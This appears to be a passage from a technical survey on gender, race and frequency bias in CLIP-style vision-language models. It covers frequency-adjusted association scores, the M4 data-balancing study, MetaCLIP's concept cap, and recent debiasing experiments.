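The mean of s is 0.015 for the White names and zero for the Black names. Dividing the difference by 0.0114, the standard deviation of all eight values, gives a d of 1.3. In the usual test, this would count as a very large preference for White names.

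But the White names are also more common, and within each group the more common names have higher scores. The researcher therefore fits

s = a + b × log₁₀(captions) + c × W

where W is 1 for White names and 0 for Black names. The slope b is the change in s when a name becomes ten times as common, and c is the difference between White and Black names that are equally common. The calculation goes as follows:

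1. Among the Black names, s rises by 0.020 between 100 and 10,000 captions. Among the White names, it rises by 0.020 between 1,000 and 100,000. Both are hundredfold increases, and the fitted slope b is 0.010 per tenfold increase.
2. The average of log₁₀(captions) is 3 for the Black names and 4 for the White names. This is a tenfold difference, so frequency predicts a gap of 0.010.
3. The raw gap is 0.015, so c is 0.005. At 10,000 captions, for example, the fitted score is 0.010 for a Black name and 0.015 for a White one.

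At equal frequency, d falls from 1.3 to about 0.4, so about two thirds of the raw score is associated with frequency. With only eight names, the 95% confidence interval for c runs from about −0.003 to 0.013. This range includes zero, so the researcher would need many more names to tell whether any of the score remains at equal frequency.

In this example, both groups include names with 1,000 and 10,000 captions, so the comparison at equal frequency uses names in the data. If every White name were more common than every Black name, c would depend on extending the line beyond the data, as it did for the students in the IAT study. When choosing names, overlap in frequency between the two groups therefore matters more than exactly matched averages.

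The formula also assumes that frequency has the same effect in both groups, which may be wrong. If CLIP has barely learned the rare names, they may all score close to zero, and a real difference between the groups may appear only among common names. In that case, the researcher should fit a separate slope for each group and report the gap at several frequencies, because a single adjusted score would hide the pattern.

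The regression could also include the number of tokens in each name, because rare names are more often split into pieces. As with the familiarity measure in the IAT study, errors in the counts would leave too much of the gap in c, which is a concern when the counts come from a public data set that only resembles the model's training data. The slope also doesn't prove that frequency causes the difference, since common names may appear in happier captions. Training a CLIP model on captions with shuffled words would help separate the effect of frequency from that of the captions, but it would take much more compute than the regression.

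The age tests would suit this method well because Ghate and colleagues have already proposed rarity as an explanation. If they are right, the preference for young people's names should shrink when the names are equally common. It might even reverse, which would match the results for photographs. If it stays the same, something else about the names must be responsible.

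## Rebalancing the training data

On LAION-400M, the share of women in a role's pictures predicts CLIP's gender lean for that role fairly well. To test whether such counts cause this lean, researchers have to change them and retrain the model. At Google DeepMind, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this with more than 150 models in *CLIP the Bias*. They trained each CLIP model on a billion image-caption pairs from WebLI, Google's private web collection.

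### Equal groups and independence

The researchers set two targets for the data. Equal representation means that women and men appear equally often. Independence means that each occupation appears in the same share of pictures of women as of pictures of men, so its PMI with both is zero.

Data can meet one target without meeting the other. Suppose a data set has 1,000 pictures, each showing one person. The table gives the original counts and the counts left after deleting the fewest pictures needed to reach each target.

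| | Original | Equal groups only | Independence only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, nurses | 80 | 80 | 11 | 20 |
| Men, nurses | 20 | 13 | 20 | 20 |
| Women, other jobs | 320 | 320 | 320 | 320 |
| Men, other jobs | 580 | 387 | 580 | 320 |
| Women's share of the data | 40% | 50% | 36% | 50% |
| Nurses among women | 20% | 20% | 3% | 6% |
| Nurses among men | 3% | 3% | 3% | 6% |

Deleting a third of the men at random leaves equal numbers of men and women, but the women are still six times as likely to be nurses. Deleting only female nurses removes that difference but leaves women a minority. Equalizing both the number of men and women and their share of nurses requires deleting 320 of the 1,000 pictures.

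The algorithm, called M4, gives each picture a weight q between 0 and 1, which is its probability of staying in the data. Let s be 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and let y be 1 for a nurse and 0 for anyone else. The weights have to satisfy

average of q × (s − ½) = 0

average of q × (s − ½) × y = 0

The top line makes the remaining women and men equal in number, and the bottom line makes the remaining female and male nurses equal in number. In the example, q is 0.25 for female nurses, 1 for male nurses, 1 for other women and 0.55 for other men.

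When there are many occupations, M4 finds the weights by processing the pictures one at a time and updating a penalty for each condition. If the nurses so far are mostly women, the penalty lowers the weight of the next female nurse and raises that of the next male one. The researchers proved that this procedure finds the best weights. They could keep 90% of the pairs in their data, far more than in the example, presumably because many web pictures show no people.

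One study identified gender and occupation from the picture and the caption separately, then balanced every combination of gender and occupation. A photograph of a man with the caption "doctor" therefore counts as a link between men and doctors, even though the caption doesn't mention gender. This avoids much of the reporting bias that affects caption counts.

M4 may do little for rare occupations because it allows each average to differ from zero by a small tolerance. If an occupation appears in one picture in 10,000, always with a woman and never with a man, its average is only 0.00005, which is within a tolerance of 0.0001.

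### What happened to the models' biases

To test for a general preference, the researchers showed each model 8,000 ImageNet pictures and compared the probabilities it gave to "man" and "woman". Few ImageNet pictures show people, so most give no reason to favor either word. Models trained on the original data favored "man", and balancing the data reduced this preference.

More data from the same source did not reduce gender bias. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, trained models on 1, 10 and 100 billion image-text pairs. Every model matched 83% to 88% of random ImageNet pictures to "Male" rather than "Female". Links between gender and occupation were also no weaker at 100 billion pairs than at 10 billion.

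A perfectly trained CLIP corrects for how common each caption is, so the larger number of men may not directly cause the preference for "man". But if cars and tools appear mostly with men, a picture of a car will raise the score of "man" even when nobody is in it. Consistent with this, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found that the preference shrank further when they also made gender independent of 42 other things, such as cars, tools and briefcases.

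Balancing also weakened the links between gender and occupation. The clearest figures come from SigLIP, a variant of CLIP that judges each image-caption pair on its own. The researchers gave the model a random picture of a man and a random picture of a woman and had it choose which showed, for example, a nurse. For the occupation with the largest gap, the difference between how often it chose the man and how often it chose the woman fell as follows.

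| Test pictures | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace (faces) | 38.8 points | 29.9 points |
| UTKFace (faces) | 38.2 points | 33.7 points |
| MIAP (people in everyday scenes) | 28.4 points | 20.5 points |

After balancing, the model chose the same gender about 65% of the time on FairFace, down from about 69%. Between 72% and 88% of the original gap remained. These figures describe only the worst occupation, which may differ before and after balancing.

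The balanced CLIP models could still tell men from women about as well as the others, so their lower bias did not come from losing the ability to recognise gender.

### Balancing early or late

In some training runs, the researchers switched between the original and the balanced data partway through. The general preference for "man" depended mostly on which data came last, even when that data made up only the final 10% of training. Short further training on balanced data can therefore remove much of this preference, and similarly short training on ordinary web data can bring it back.

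The links between gender and occupation changed gradually with the amount of training that used balanced data, whether that part came first or last. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues therefore recommend balancing the data from the start. These links may behave differently from a general preference because the preference is a single shift that affects all pictures, while the model has to learn or unlearn each occupation's link with gender separately.

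This gradual change is the best evidence here that co-occurrence is a cause of the models' stereotypes, because the researchers chose which data each model received. The more balanced data a model received, the weaker its stereotypes were.

However, besides changing co-occurrence, balancing also equalised the groups and removed about a quarter of the objects labelled "adult". Equal groups alone shouldn't matter much, because deleting men at random doesn't change what share of them are nurses. Having fewer pictures of people could matter, since a model trained on fewer of them may learn all occupations less well. The researchers trained models on data from which they had deleted people at random, but they reported only those models' accuracy. Measuring the same models' stereotypes would show how much of the reduction came from co-occurrence.

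### Things that stand in for gender

Most of the SigLIP gap remained after balancing, which shows that changing direct co-occurrence has a limited effect. One explanation is that other things in the pictures act as proxies for gender, like the helmets in the welder example. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues give the example of pilots, whom CLIP could link with men through cockpit machinery even if the data show equal numbers of male and female pilots.

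*Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) provides some evidence that equal numbers of men and women in a dataset don't guarantee equal results if the backgrounds differ. In a set of photographs balanced by gender, the difference in CLIP's accuracy between men and women was correlated with how strongly each gender was associated with the surroundings, measured by pointwise mutual information (PMI).

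Also making gender independent of the 42 stand-ins gave a worse result than balancing gender and occupation alone, though it should have weakened the link between them further. The researchers think the added conditions conflicted with the original ones because M4 could not satisfy them all by deleting pictures. They also point out that balancing an incomplete list of stand-ins can strengthen the remaining indirect links. A language model suggested their list, so the list is probably incomplete.

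The SigLIP models were trained on the data with stand-ins, so simpler balancing might have reduced their gaps more. Errors in the labels could also explain part of the remaining gaps, since M4 can balance only the genders and occupations that the labelling programs detect. The experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Effects on accuracy

Balancing made CLIP slightly better at classifying pictures but worse at matching photographs with their captions, and both effects were statistically significant. This is probably because M4 deletes pictures of people. Most classification tests contain few people, so deleting those pictures leaves more of the training for birds, cars and textures. But in COCO, the source of one of the matching tests, about 40% of the images have captions that mention people.

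The researchers checked this by deleting pairs with people at random, without balancing anything. Classification again improved and matching got worse. Replacing words such as "she" and "gentlemen" with neutral ones, instead of deleting pairs, largely avoided the decline in matching.

In the SigLIP experiment, pairs whose picture and caption didn't fit well together were removed before balancing. With balancing, accuracy on ImageNet then rose from 77.0% to 77.5%, and the right COCO caption was among the model's top five 87.1% of the time, up from 86.0%. But Wang and colleagues found that this kind of filtering lowered performance on tests with pictures from different cultures, even though it helped on standard Western ones.

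### A cap on each concept

In *Demystifying CLIP Data*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2023) changed term frequency instead. They wanted to reconstruct how OpenAI had selected CLIP's training data, and called their version MetaCLIP. It starts with 500,000 words and phrases, mostly from Wikipedia, and counts how many captions contain each. In a pool of 1.6 billion image-caption pairs, 16,000 of these entries accounted for 94.5% of all matches, and 114,000 had none.

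If an entry has n matches, it selects each of its captions with probability

min(1, 20,000 / n)

Rebalancing selects all 5,000 captions that match a rare bird's name, but only about one in 2,700 of the 54 million that match "photo". An image-caption pair stays in the data if it is selected for any entry in its caption. Xu and colleagues write that only 20,000 captions with "photo" remain, but the number must be higher, because a caption such as "photo of a kingbird" can also be selected for "kingbird".

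The cap therefore makes the data more even without making all concepts equally common. Parashar and colleagues add that some entries overlap, such as "sneaker" and "running shoes", so some concepts get more than one allowance. The method also does not account for image content. *DINOv2 Meets Text* (2024) proposes grouping the images by content and taking fewer from the largest groups, in addition to capping the captions.

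Unlike M4, the cap isn't meant to change which groups appear with which attributes. If it randomly removes half of the 100 nurses in the example, about 40 women and 10 men remain, so women are still about four fifths of the nurses. *The Benefits of Balance* (2024) describes this type of selection as adjusting the distribution of keywords. Researchers can use the cap to test whether term frequency affects what CLIP learns, but not whether co-occurrence causes stereotypes.

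Term frequency appears to matter. With 400 million pairs in each case and the same amount of training, ImageNet accuracy was 65.5% with the cap and 60.8% without it. Training on the whole pool of 1.6 billion pairs gave 61.9%, so the extra examples of common concepts didn't make up for the imbalance. Compared with the whole pool, the cap raised accuracy on bird species from 50.8% to 63.4% but lowered it on car models from 77.0% to 70.7%. The cap also removes many uninformative captions, such as "untitled photo", which may account for part of the overall gain.

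Xu and colleagues didn't measure social bias. In the comparison of 131 CLIP models, those trained on MetaCLIP's data had association scores close to those of models trained on LAION, which has no such cap. The data sets differ in other ways, but one would expect this similarity if the scores depend more on which things appear together than on how common each word is.

The same rule can change co-occurrence if researchers apply it to combinations. *MicroCLIP* (2026), a model for microscope images, caps each combination of cell structure and cell type at 5,000. In the nurse example, capping each of the four combinations at 20 would leave 20 pictures in each and meet both of M4's targets, but it would discard 92% of the data.

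### Changing the training signal

Another option is to change what the model learns from each example and leave the data alone. *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* (2024) tried this for rare words in a small text model. Normally, a model that predicts hidden words learns to give all of the probability to the correct word. With Syntactic Smoothing, the correct word gets 1 − α, and the remaining α goes to words that occur as the same parts of speech. A rare noun therefore also gets some of the learning signal from common nouns.

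The researchers tested the model on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, such as "Grace's piano teachers are known" and "Grace's piano teachers are replied". They measured frequency bias as accuracy on pairs where the correct sentence had the more common words, minus accuracy on pairs where it had the rarer ones. With α at 0.5, this bias fell from 9.8 percentage points to −0.2, while overall accuracy rose from 71.4% to 72.1%. Spreading the same α evenly over all words reduced the bias to 2.7 points, so most of the reduction didn't depend on grammar.

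The average cosine similarity of random words also fell, from 0.51 to 0.34. This could make cosine-based association tests more reliable, but the study didn't run any. It also didn't test whether the method reduces bias against rare names, though the researchers suspect it might. Smoothing would move a rare name closer to nouns in general, but it wouldn't teach the model anything about people with that name. The model was very small and was trained on only about 10 million words of English.

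### Interventions from 2025 and 2026

Later experiments on vision-language models have mostly been narrower. Wang and colleagues took seven rare languages, including Maori and Telugu, that together made up 0.8% of the training data, and raised each to 1%. The model became much better at matching pictures with captions in these languages and slightly worse in the common ones. Base rates therefore affect how well a model works for a group of users, even though equalizing them doesn't remove stereotypes.

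*Freeze and Reveal* (2025) used counterfactual data augmentation, which adds examples with the gender changed, on CLIP and on PaliGemma2, a model that writes text about pictures. This reduced the gender gap by 6%. A method that chose examples by how stereotypical they were reduced it by 3% with a third of the data. The CLIP experiments would lead us to expect such small gains if the models had already learned their associations from much larger data sets. The image encoder was more biased than the text encoder in CLIP but less biased in PaliGemma2, so the same change to the data may not work equally well in both models.

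Examples in a prompt can also shift a trained model's bias. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026) gave six models example pictures with captions before asking them to describe a new picture. Examples that showed one gender shifted the results towards that gender, mainly by making the models worse at describing the other. The effect appeared in captions and pronouns but not in answers to questions about pictures. Replacing the example photographs with generated images but keeping the captions reduced the bias.

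Image generators trained on the same data can show different amounts of bias. *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025) trained generators of different depths on a set of celebrity photographs that was 58% female. The basic version roughly reproduced that share, while deeper versions exaggerated it. A mismatch between prompts and captions explained much of Stable Diffusion's apparent exaggeration, but it can't explain this result because these generators used no prompts. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) found that the settings used to generate pictures also change how much a model exaggerates bias, without retraining.

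Newer versions of Stable Diffusion still underrepresent women in pictures of scientists. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compared pictures from four versions with US employment data. Women make up 48% of scientists in those data but only 1% to 18% of the scientists in the pictures. Because the paper compares the pictures with the workforce and not with the training data, it doesn't show how much of the gap the models added.

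Rebalancing could reduce such gaps, but it requires access to the training data or the model's parameters, and often expensive retraining. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026) cites these requirements as reasons to correct images during generation instead. Such corrections can help users of a closed model, but they leave the training counts unchanged, so they provide no evidence about whether those counts caused the bias.
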